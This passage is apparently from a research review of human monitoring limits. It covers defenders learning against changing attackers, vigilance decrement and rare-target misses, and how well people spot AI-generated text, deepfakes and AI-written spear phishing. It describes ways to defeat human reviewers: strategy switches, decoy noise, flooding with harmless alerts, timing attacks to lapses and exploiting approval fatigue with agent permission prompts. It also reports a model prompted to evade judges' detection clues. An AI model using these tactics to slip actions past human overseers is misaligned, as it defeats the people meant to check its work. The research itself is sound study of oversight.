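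Losses and disruptions fell over the seven episodes for people who faced Beeline, but not significantly for those who faced Meander. Recovery times didn't improve reliably in either group, so the Beeline group had become better at keeping the attacker away from the server but not at removing it once it got there. Prebot and colleagues think Beeline was easier to learn because it took a shorter, more consistent route. They also point out that the Beeline group had more room to improve and only caught up with the other group.

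The researchers classified most of the defenders' actions as reactive (such as cleaning a machine the attacker already controlled), proactive (such as blocking an attack before it succeeded) or passive (monitoring and analysing).

| Share of actions | Beeline | Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 27% | 26% |
| Proactive | 19% | 15% |
| Passive | 48% | 45% |

Over the episodes, reactive actions became less common and proactive ones more common, though the rise in proactive actions was statistically significant only against Beeline. People who acted proactively more often also lost fewer points, with a rank correlation of 0.66. This correlation is less informative than it looks because a high proactive share partly means that the person's defence was working. An action counted as proactive if it prevented a machine from being compromised, blocked a first attempt on the critical server or repeated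 an earlier success.

Participants with a stronger security background tended to lose slightly more points. Prebot and colleagues suggest that they spent too many steps analysing. However, the correlation is weak, and only 12 of the 120 participants had both more than five years of security experience and a relevant master's degree. Professional knowledge also may not help in a simplified game.

Beeline was fast only in that it needed fewer steps. Players had no time limit, and the attacker waited for each of their decisions, so the experiment didn't test machine speed. It didn't test relearning either, because each player faced the same strategy throughout all seven episodes. The human version also had no simulated staff using the network (Du, Prebot and Gonzalez, 2024, *Turing-like Experiment in a Cyber Defense Game*), so ordinary activity couldn't raise false alarms.

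Du and colleagues also had an instance-based model play the defender, choosing a machine and an action from the information a person would see. Like people, the model lost more to Beeline than to Meander at first, then improved more against Beeline. Over 2,000 episodes it improved against Meander too, so people may have failed to learn Meander's behaviour because they had only seven episodes. On average, people learned more efficiently than the model. The comparison covers only average losses, so individuals may have learned in ways quite unlike the model.

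### An attacker that becomes less random

*Bounded Reasoning* comes closer to testing people against a changing opponent. Its 80 players, who all said they worked in software or IT, defended for 40 rounds against an attacker that learned from its own payoffs. In each round, the player protected one of six machines while the attacker picked one to hit. The attacker began with mostly random moves and increasingly repeated those that had worked. Half the players also saw forecasts, based on the attacker's current strategy, of how an attack was likely to move through the network.

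The researchers compared the players with two automated defenders in the same game.

| Rounds | Attacker's random moves | Higher average scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 66% | People |
| 11–20 | 32% | Programs |
| 21–30 | 16% | People |
| 31–40 | 8% | People |

Only weak evidence suggests that people cope better than programs once an attacker has a clear goal. The gaps are small, and the spreads overlap in every stage. The researchers treat the comparison as descriptive because 40 people and 40 runs of a program aren't the same kind of sample and can't be tested against each other as if they were. The programs also started with mostly random moves, which may explain why people led in the first ten rounds.

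The score can barely separate good play from bad, because it measures the share of all data that stays protected and the attacker can take only one machine per round. If the six machines held equal amounts of data, a defender who guessed wrong every time would score 0.833 and one who chose at random would average 0.861. Players averaged 0.859 with the forecasts and 0.853 without. The real machines held different amounts, so these numbers don't prove that players were guessing.

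The forecasts made no reliable difference. The 95% confidence interval for their effect was −0.006 to 0.019, and a study of this size could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Players also chose which version to join by accepting one of two job listings, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

A much clearer result is that players chose the same machine again more often after a successful defence than after a failure. With the forecasts, they repeated their choice 36% of the time after a success and 13% after a failure. Without the forecasts, the figures were 27% and 8%. Choosing at random would give 17% in every case, and the automated defenders showed no comparable pattern. The researchers see this as consistent with prospect theory, in which losses weigh more than equal gains, but note that a simple habit of staying after a win and moving after a loss would produce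 the same pattern. Instance-based learning would also predict it, because a recent success raises an action's blended value.

An attacker can exploit this habit, whatever its cause. After a failed defence, the player is less likely to guard the same machine next than any other, so the attacker should hit that machine. If the defence succeeded, the attacker should choose a different one.

Everyone in this experiment faced an attacker that became less random on the same schedule. There was no comparison group whose attacker stayed the same, so the results can't show how much the change hurt people's performance or how long they took to notice it.

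### How quickly a running estimate catches up

The other way to model learning needs no store of memories. The learner keeps one estimate $V$ and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + a\,(r - V).$$

The learning rate $a$ lies between 0 and 1. For the defender with two servers, $V$ could be her estimate of the probability that the next attack targets the mail server, with $r = 1$ when an attack does and $r = 0$ otherwise. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* applies the same rule to people judging whether an automated adviser is right, and compares it with a model that counts all past successes and failures equally. Under the update rule, each outcome counts only $1-a$ times as much as the one after it, so older outcomes matter less.

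After $n$ observations, $(1-a)^n$ of the original error remains. Suppose $a = 0.2$ and the defender is certain that attacks go for the mail server when the attacker switches completely to the file server. Her estimate of the probability that the next attack targets the mail server falls from 1 to 0.8 after one attack, 0.64 after two, 0.33 after five and 0.11 after ten. Unlike in instance-based learning, once she is certain, she needs the same number of attacks to relearn whether the attacker used its old target for 50 rounds or 500.

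An attacker can also switch again before the defender catches up. The table shows how often she guards the wrong server if the attacker switches at regular intervals and she always sees where it struck and guards the server she thinks is more likely to be attacked.

| Rounds between switches | Wrong server, $a = 0.2$ | Wrong server, $a = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 2% |
| 20 | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
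| 5 | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With the lower learning rate, the defender does worse than a coin flip against an attacker that switches every three rounds. When the attacker switches every round, both learning rates fail completely, because the rule tracks how often events happen and ignores their order. A person would probably notice such a simple alternation, but the players in the 2017 game found only part of a pattern that wasn't much more complicated.

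The higher learning rate does better in the table, but it can lead the defender to stop fewer attacks when outcomes are noisy. Suppose the attacker never changes strategy and strikes the mail server at random in 75% of rounds. The defender should guard the mail server every time, which stops 75% of attacks. With $a = 0.6$, a single strike on the file server pulls her estimate below one-half, so she always guards whichever server was hit last and stops only $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or 62.5%, of attacks. In the long run, the standard deviation of her estimate is $\sqrt{a/(2-a)}$ times that of a single outcome, which gives 0.28 for the higher rate and 0.14 for the lower one. At the lower rate, her estimate seldom falls below one-half.

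### Do people adjust their learning rate?

A good learner would use a high learning rate when the environment is changing and a low one when it is stable but noisy. Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people do this. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle, only one of which was correct on each trial. In the stable phase, blue was correct in 75% of 120 trials. In the changeable phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, but which colour this was switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the stable phase first, and half did the changeable phase first.

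People gave new outcomes more weight in the changeable phase. Their learning rates were close to those of an ideal statistical learner, a program that estimated both the probability of blue and how quickly that probability was changing. The program also predicted their choices better than update rules did, even when the rules' learning rates were fitted to each person.

But even the ideal learner needed time. In the stable-first order, the program had seen 120 trials when the probability of blue fell from 75% to 20%. Fifteen trials later, it still couldn't distinguish a real change from a run of unusual outcomes. After another 25, its confidence had recovered. An attacker who makes a comparable change can therefore expect even a perfect learner to be unsure of it for a time.

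*Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports that participants had an average learning rate of 0.39 in a task with no changes, 0.55 with some and 0.75 with many, all well above 0.2. At 0.39, less than a tenth of the old error remains after five observations. Rates estimated in one task may not carry over to another, but people in a short game could well relearn faster than the 0.2 column in the table suggests and have estimates that are more affected by noise.

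People can also raise their learning rate briefly and then lower it again. Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating*, start from the principle that a surprise should change beliefs more if it comes from a fundamental change than if it comes from chance. In *Consistency within change*, 219 people moved a bucket to where they expected the next particle to land. When the landing place suddenly shifted, they moved the bucket much further than usual towards the latest particle, and their learning rates fell again within a few trials.

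The brain may be able to track an attacker's changing strategy with simple update rules rather than elaborate statistics. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2013) showed that a mixture of a few such rules with different learning rates comes close to the ideal solution and matches human performance. The estimate can rely on the fast rules after a change and on the slow ones, which keep it steady, at other times.

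A defender has to track how likely each server is to be attacked, which is harder than tracking where particles land. A particle that lands far from the bucket is an obvious surprise, but one attack on an unexpected server could easily be chance. In *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, 96 people tracked magnitudes and probabilities as they changed. Their estimates correlated with the ideal estimates at 0.96 for magnitudes but only 0.80 for probabilities. People did adjust their learning rates after a probability changed, though not in the same way as for magnitudes.

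*Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, an animal study, calls the evidence on learning rates equivocal, since some experiments found higher rates in more changeable environments and others found lower ones. Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, add that there has been less evidence that people respond sensibly to noise than to change. This matters for security because an attacker can create noise by launching a few low-effort decoy attacks. A defender who mistakes them for a new strategy may abandon a correct belief.

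### Attackers that switch in mid-session

A direct test would have people learn one attacker's strategy, change it without warning halfway through, and count the rounds until they recover, with a comparison group whose attacker stays the same. Few such experiments appear to have been published. Prebot and colleagues leave attackers that change during the game to future work, although they cite simulations in which such attackers exposed a weakness in both cognitive models and automated defences. The attacker in *Bounded Reasoning* changed gradually and for all participants. The 2017 game included an attacker that responded to each player, but its rule for responding stayed the same for all 100 rounds.

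The psychological experiments include sudden changes, but their environments are non-stationary rather than adversarial. In Behrens and colleagues' task, blue and green swapped on a schedule that did not depend on the player's beliefs. An adaptive attacker would try to switch when the defender was most committed to the old pattern. *Morshed* (2020) models such an attacker. The defender estimates the likelihood of each route into a network from the last $N$ attacks, and the attacker exploits this by taking the route it has used least in that period. With two routes, this comes close to alternating between them, the pattern that completely defeats the update rule. However, this attacker is an algorithm in a theoretical model, and its strategy depends on knowledge of how the defender learns.

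Real defenders would also take far longer to relearn, because they see attacks less often and get poorer feedback than the players did. The learning times above are measured in observed attacks, not minutes or actions. If one action in 1,000 is hostile, a reviewer who catches half of the hostile actions and never hears about the rest would need to review about 20,000 actions to observe ten attacks.

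## Attention experiments on rare signals, fast events and long watches

A reviewer who must read 20,000 actions to see ten attacks also has to stay attentive through the harmless ones. Psychologists have studied this problem since 1943, when Norman Mackworth began investigating why British radar operators were missing German submarines.

### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth imitated the radar screen with a six-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face, one step a second. The watcher had to report its occasional double steps. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 double steps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so the base rate of double steps was 1% or a little less.

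Some people watched for rare signals for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection rates dropped sharply after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. The break restored performance completely. This fall in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, found that most later research also showed a steep early drop followed by a much slower decline.

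Mackworth also tried to keep people alert. One group watched the clock for two hours while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but they caught far more double steps just after it. Another group followed an aircraft on a second display and was told that signals would become more frequent once it entered a danger zone, which made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) concludes from Mackworth's work that interruptions and feedback help, but urging people to be attentive doesn't. The call both interrupted people and encouraged them, so its effect alone can't show which mattered.

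### Why the catch rate falls

A watcher's catch rate can fall because her threshold has become stricter, her sensitivity has dropped, or she has stopped looking for part of the time. The table shows all three possibilities for the reviewer from the earlier example.

| Reviewer's state | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Calculated $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Stricter threshold | 73% | 1% | 2.9 |
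| Lower sensitivity | 73% | 5% | 2.3 |
| Looks away a fifth of the time | 72% | 4% | 2.3 |

The catch rate is almost the same in the last three rows. The false alarm rate distinguishes the stricter threshold from the other two, but it differs little between lost sensitivity and looking away.

Researchers have disagreed about which of these happens ever since they first applied detection theory to the problem. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline to a stricter threshold, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a real loss of sensitivity. To reconcile these findings, Parasuraman proposed in the 1970s that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and the watcher had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the loudness of earlier tones. But when See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions in 1995, they found losses of sensitivity in many other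 kinds of task too.

Some of those losses may come from the way researchers calculate sensitivity. Watchers in these experiments raise very few false alarms, and a rate near zero can't fall much further. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 harmless items in each half-hour, and her threshold rises until her underlying false alarm rate drops from 1% to 0.1% and her catch rate from 73% to 43%. Her $d'$ is still 2.9. But she will probably raise no false alarms in the second half-hour, and $d'$ can't be calculated from a rate of zero. A common fix replaces the zero with half a false alarm, or 0.5%, which gives a $d'$ of 2.4, so she appears to have lost sensitivity when only her threshold has changed.

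Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in names of other animals, which are easier to mistake for targets and so draw more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall when they analysed all the words together, but when they compared the targets with only these lures, sensitivity held steady while the threshold still rose. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false alarm rates can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, but think it goes too far to reject sensitivity loss in every task. Newer methods that estimate lapses separately haven't settled whether sensitivity falls. One study found lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses, while Hemmerich and colleagues report that later studies with the same method found only the stricter threshold and more lapses.

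Researchers also disagree about the underlying cause. According to resource theory, constant judgement without rest uses up a limited supply of attention. According to underload theories, the task is too dull to keep anyone's mind on it. On a third account, people begin by expecting too many signals, learn how rare they are, and report fewer as a result. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports the third account, which also explains why the threshold would rise.

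Mackworth's telephone call revived people's performance without giving them a rest, which is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of resource theory. Underload theories have trouble explaining why people rate these apparently easy tasks as hard work. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate at once, in different proportions in different tasks. The remedy depends on the mixture. Telling a reviewer to stop more items might correct a threshold that is too strict, but it won't help if she isn't looking at the screen.

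### More events in the same minute

The event rate is the number of items a person has to check per minute, hostile or not. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2014) varied both the event rate and the base rate in a simulated security task. Their longer account, *Cyber Vigilance* (2016), describes 24 volunteers at a US Air Force base who monitored lists of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. Each update added a line at the top, and the volunteer had three seconds to press a key if an address and port in it matched a pair further down.

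Six people worked in each of four conditions. These are their catch rates:

| Updates with an attack | Updates per minute | Minutes 1–10 | 11–20 | 21–30 | 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 20% | 16 | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |
| 5% | 8 | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 5% | 16 | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |

Speed had the largest effect. At the slower rate, people caught about 89% of attacks, whether common or rare. At the faster rate, they caught 77% of the common attacks and 56% of the rare ones. This suggests that rarity reduces detection most when events come quickly, but the interaction between speed and rarity narrowly missed statistical significance.

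The experimenters kept the percentage of attacks fixed when they doubled the speed, so the faster groups also saw twice as many attacks. An attacker hiding in heavier traffic would keep the number of attacks the same, so attacks would make up a smaller share of the traffic. For example, if total traffic rose from 8 to 16 updates a minute while attacks stayed at 1.6 a minute, the hostile share would fall from 20% to 10%. No group faced that combination, but its catch rate would probably have fallen between the 56% and 77% of the two fast groups, well below the 89% at the slower speed.

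The evidence for a decline over time is weaker. On average, catch rates stayed at about 80% for half an hour and then dropped to 69%, so Sawyer and colleagues suggest 30-minute shifts. But each group was tiny, and in the slow group with rare attacks, the drop from 96% to 75% means that six people together caught 18 of 24 attacks instead of 23. The fast group with common attacks didn't decline. The researchers didn't analyse false alarms because the rate was below 1%, so it's unclear whether participants became worse at detecting attacks or more reluctant to report them.

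Even the fast condition allowed 3.75 seconds per update. Sawyer and colleagues chose it because people in pilot tests couldn't do the task effectively at 24 or more updates a minute (one every 2.5 seconds). That limit depends on how much a person has to compare in each update. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched images that each lasted 0.8 seconds and looked for the few that lasted 1.2. They could do this much faster task, though their detection rate still declined over time. Reading a permission prompt with an unfamiliar command is more like checking the list of addresses than timing an image.

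### Rare targets that stay on the screen

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes vigilance tasks, where the signal is brief, from visual search, where the image stays in view. A double step on Mackworth's clock is gone in a second, whereas a suitcase X-ray remains on screen until the screener moves on, as does a permission prompt. The paper also notes that breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

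In visual search, people miss a larger fraction of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that reducing the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners as well.

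The best current estimate of what causes the low-prevalence effect comes from *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a target base rate of 40–60% with one of 1–30%. People's thresholds for reporting a target were much stricter when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger threshold shifts, which could mean that some weak results went unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Most of the low base rates were between 2% and 5%, so the analysis provides little evidence about rates as low as one hostile action in 1,000.

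A stricter threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. Detection theory gives the threshold that minimises the expected cost of errors, measured in standard deviations above the average harmless item:

$$x = \frac{d'}{2} + \frac{1}{d'}\ln\left(\frac{1-b}{b}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right).$$

Here $b$ is the base rate, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Take a searcher with a $d'$ of 2.93 who regards both errors as equally bad. She should miss 7% of targets at a base rate of 50%, and 54% at a base rate of 1%. By this standard, missing 30% is rather cautious. But if a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, her best threshold at 1% is the same as in the 50% case. She then misses only 7% of targets, but stops seven or eight harmless items for each target she catches. People in these experiments may be trying to keep their total errors low, which is the wrong aim when a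 single miss could expose a company's passwords.

Feedback makes the effect stronger. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts when people were told after every image whether they had been right, probably because they learn how rare targets are from a long run of correct "nothing there" answers. In some applied tasks, including spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. Laboratory studies that give feedback after every trial may therefore exaggerate the problem for reviewers who rarely learn whether they were right. Those reviewers could instead start to flag more borderline items, because people who sort items one at a time without feedback sometimes broaden a category as it becomes rarer.

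Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. They measured how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If such lapses were the main cause everywhere, calculated sensitivity should usually fall when targets become rare, as it does in the last row of the earlier table, but the meta-analysis found no reliable fall.

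### Attempts to reduce the misses

Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, reviewed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. These included having people search in pairs, forcing them to respond more slowly, and adding other, more common targets. Only one remedy increased detection of rare targets. The researchers inserted short bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, then returned to rare targets without feedback. People kept the looser threshold from the bursts, so false alarms rose too.

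False feedback can move the threshold in the same direction. Researchers tell people that they missed targets when there were none, so targets seem more common than they are. Rewards can also help: in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but rarity still affected their performance more than reward did. In security work, a supervisor could plant test cases among the real ones and count how many the reviewer catches, but *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

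### Malicious emails at 1%, 5% and 20%

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested the low-prevalence effect in a simulated office job. Each participant handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy followed a logarithmic curve, falling faster as attacks became rarer. At 1%, each participant saw only three attacks, so any one person's catch rate is a very rough measurement.

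Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes more attacks leaves people worse at catching the rest. Suppose 100 attacks reach a reviewer who misses 10% of them, so 10 succeed. A filter then removes 80 of the attacks, but her miss rate triples to 30%, so 6 of the remaining 20 succeed. The filter still reduces successful attacks, but by 40% instead of the 80% expected if her miss rate had stayed the same.

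### How an attacker could use these findings

An attacker who acts rarely is more likely to succeed on each attempt but makes fewer attempts. At the faster speed in Sawyer and colleagues' monitoring task, people missed 23% of attacks when attacks made up a fifth of updates and 44% when they made up a twentieth. At those rates, about 46 attacks would succeed over 1,000 updates if attacks were frequent, and 22 if they were rare. Attacking rarely therefore suits an intruder who needs only one success, or who expects to lose access after being caught.

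*Improving cyber attack detection through computer modeling* (2012) describes a simulation in which waiting also helped the attacker. Dutt and colleagues modelled a security analyst with instance-based learning. The model was worse at detecting attackers who held back their threats until the end, because memories that indicate an attack were by then harder to retrieve. The analyst was a program, so the result reflects how the theory treats memory, not human tiredness. An attacker who wanted to exploit tiredness would have to know when the monitor's shift began.

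An attacker can avoid the tradeoff by flooding the monitor with harmless alerts, which makes attacks a smaller share of the traffic without reducing their number. Sawyer and colleagues call this a "prevalence denial attack". The attacker sends material that software will flag but a person will easily dismiss. Cutting the base rate from 20% to 5% in their slow condition would take 24 extra harmless updates a minute, for a total of 32, which is already faster than the rate at which their pilot participants failed. The defender can hire more people so each sees fewer events, but attacks would still be only 5% of what each person sees. A flood may also give the attacker away, and security centres already struggle with false alarms even without deliberate flooding.

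Sawyer and colleagues proposed this attack but didn't test it. In the experiments described here, researchers set the signals or their frequency, and no opponent watched the person monitoring and attacked when her attention failed. A direct test would give an adaptive attacker some clue to her attention and compare it with an attacker that struck equally often at random times.

Response time may indicate how attentive a person is. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people who responded quickly to a light were also at their best in detecting signals and avoiding false reports. With permission prompts, a quick response might instead indicate inattention, since a programmer with approval fatigue may have stopped reading them. An attacker would have to learn which pattern applied to the person it faced.

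## Whether people recognise AI-generated and AI-tailored material

A reviewer who reads every item carefully will still approve a hostile one that looks harmless to her. AI models can now produce such items cheaply, and dozens of experiments have measured how well people can judge them. In most of these experiments, participants judge whether a person or a machine made something. An overseer more often has to decide whether an item is harmful, as when an email contains a fraudulent link, or find the mistake in a persuasive answer.

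Someone who is good at one of these tasks may not be good at another. A bank can use a language model to write an honest payment reminder, and a thief can type a fraudulent one by hand, so a reader who always recognised machine-written text would still need another way to spot the fraud. The programmer looking at the thirty-first prompt already knows that an AI agent wrote the command, but she still has to decide whether to run it.

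*Can Humans Tell?* (2026) measured two of these judgements separately. Participants rated news texts on one scale from human to machine and on another from real to fake. On the first scale, ratings for human and machine texts overlapped almost completely, averaging about 0.5 for each of six language models, including small ones that anyone can download. Readers who said they knew fake news well did somewhat better on both scales, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.29, so the two skills may be related.

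### Frequent users of language models as judges

The best detection results for human readers come from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). Nine paid freelancers read English non-fiction articles in batches of 60, half written by humans and half by a language model working from the same headlines. The four who didn't use language models, or used them only for things other than writing, caught 57% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, a $d'$ of about 0.1, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who often used the models for writing and editing, caught 93% and wrongly flagged 3% on the same batch, a $d'$ of about 3.3, with no training or feedback.

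Only those five read the remaining batches, which brought the total to 300 articles. The table gives the share of machine-written articles that each of them caught and the share caught by majority vote.

| Articles written by | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 97% | 87% | 90% | 93% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 80% | 100% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
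| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 100% | 87% | 93% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 90% | 17% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the judges' clues | 90% | 87% | 0% | 100% | 93% | 100% |

The majority was wrong about one article in 300. Voting helps this much only if the judges make different mistakes. If five judges each catch 90% of AI-generated articles and their misses are unrelated, the majority would catch 99%. Five judges who all rely on the same clue would miss the same articles. These five looked for different things, such as the names that models give to invented people or whether the quotations sounded natural. The other four were enough even when Judge 3 stopped catching anything.

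For the last batch, Russell and colleagues bought each judge's list of clues and instructed the model to write articles that would get past a reader who used them. The panel still caught every AI-generated article, though the judges' confidence fell and Judge 1 wrongly flagged 23% of the human-written ones. The experiment stopped after this one round of adaptation, whereas a real adversary could see which articles got through and try again.

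The panel also had no time pressure, and machine-written articles were common. The judges earned $2 an article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so each reading took four to eight minutes and a panel verdict required 20 to 40 minutes of human work. The panel flagged none of the 150 human-written articles, but that result is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, if only 1 article in 100 were machine-written, two-thirds of the flags could be false, even before any low-prevalence effect. Russell and colleagues found one excellent judge among their first five recruits, then looked for four more people with similar backgrounds, so the panel's performance is a better estimate of the best that people can do than of what a typical frequent user can do.

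### Most other readers

Subject expertise seems to help people recognise AI-generated material much less than familiarity with AI does. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews 30 recent studies. In one, experienced coaches often couldn't tell an AI-generated half-marathon plan from a colleague's. In another, 45 mental health clinicians couldn't tell AI advice from an expert's. In a third, 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

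Untrained readers are bad at recognising AI-generated text. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), people judging self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, were right 50–52% of the time across six experiments with 4,600 participants. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people were about 59% accurate on 500 texts in ten genres, while two automated detectors reached 88%.

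Practice without feedback does little to improve detection. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a learning effect too small to matter. Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* improved over the first 15 to 20 texts, but after about 30 their accuracy fell and they called more and more texts fake. The researchers put this down to fatigue. If so, fatigue lowered their threshold for calling a text fake, whereas tired watchers in the vigilance experiments report less.

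Feedback clearly helps people distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short passages, one human-written and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was human. The half who learned the answer after every pair were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others. In a choice between two items, $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{accuracy})$, so feedback raised sensitivity from about 0.2 to 0.55. That is still far below Russell and colleagues' panel, but participants' odds of a correct answer rose about 5% with each pair, more than doubling over the session.

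Readers without feedback mistakenly treated ease of reading as a sign of human writing. Their odds of being right were almost eight times higher when the human passage was the easier one to read, compared with 3.4 times higher for readers with feedback. Some people in the group without feedback were wrong so consistently that they must have seen a difference between the passages and attached the labels the wrong way round. Those readers were also least accurate when most confident, scoring below chance at the top of the confidence scale. If a supervisor sent only such a reader's doubtful cases to someone else, the reader would keep the cases they were most likely to get wrong.

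Writers also change how they write when they expect to be checked. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned roughly half of them that a detection tool would scan the result. Judges who compared one piece from each group picked the warned writer's as human 54% of the time. The difference is statistically significant over 1,999 comparisons, but these all drew on the same 21 writers, so a few naturally livelier writers in the warned group could have produced it.

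### Faces, voices and video

A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that looks or sounds real, often of a particular person. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and also counted AI-made text as a deepfake.

| Medium | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62% | 38–83% | 8 |
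| Video | 57% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52% | 37–66% | 15 |
| All | 56% | 49–62% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, so the analysis can't rule out guessing in any medium. The intervals are also too wide to rank the media. The newest meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), covers only still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. It finds a similar average accuracy of 56.1% and concludes that people do slightly better than chance. Participants were more accurate on real faces than fake ones, which suggests that people tend to call a face real when unsure.

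A person's skill at recognising AI-generated material in one medium is a poor predictor of their skill in another. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) found that people performed above chance on both faces and voices, but found no general detection ability behind these results. *Is this real?* found that people outperformed an algorithm on videos, and that the algorithm did better on images than on videos.

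Diel and colleagues found that people were 65% accurate on average in experiments that tried to help them through feedback, AI support or exaggeration of a fake's flaws. Stockner and colleagues put the figure for such experiments at 62%. Such averages can hide the fact that people have only changed how readily they call something fake. Of the 184 people in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, those who took a short course ended up 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the control group, but they had become better at spotting fake faces and worse at recognising real ones. That would happen if the course had mainly made them more suspicious.

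PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) reports on a study of 664 volunteers by Katie Gray and colleagues. Without training, people with ordinary face-recognition ability caught 31% of AI faces, and "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising real faces, caught 41%. Other participants, who had five minutes of instruction about common flaws in AI faces, caught 51% and 64% respectively. Both untrained groups scored below the 50% expected from guessing because people tend to mistake AI faces for real ones. For ordinary participants, the training did little more than remove that tendency. Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* adds that the test came straight after the lesson and was not repeated later.

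Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) got a much larger effect in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* by teaching people to attend to the whole face. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and untrained viewers often take those qualities as signs of a real person. All 45 participants improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. A Canadian team repeated the training online and found that people became faster and improved by "nearly 30 per cent", according to UVic's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*. The team says this gain was just as large as the original, which fits if the figure means percentage points and people started from roughly a third correct.

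### Personalised phishing

A phishing message tries to trick its reader into opening a link or giving up a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to one person. The reader has to recognise that the message is harmful, and researchers usually measure whether she clicks.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding and colleagues counted how many recipients clicked the link in an email. The rate was 12% for control emails, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could revise. By 2024, a program could therefore match an expert's results without an expert's labour, and the low cost lets attackers send more emails. If each of three colleagues independently has a 54% chance of clicking, an attacker who writes to all three has about a 90% chance of at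 least one click.

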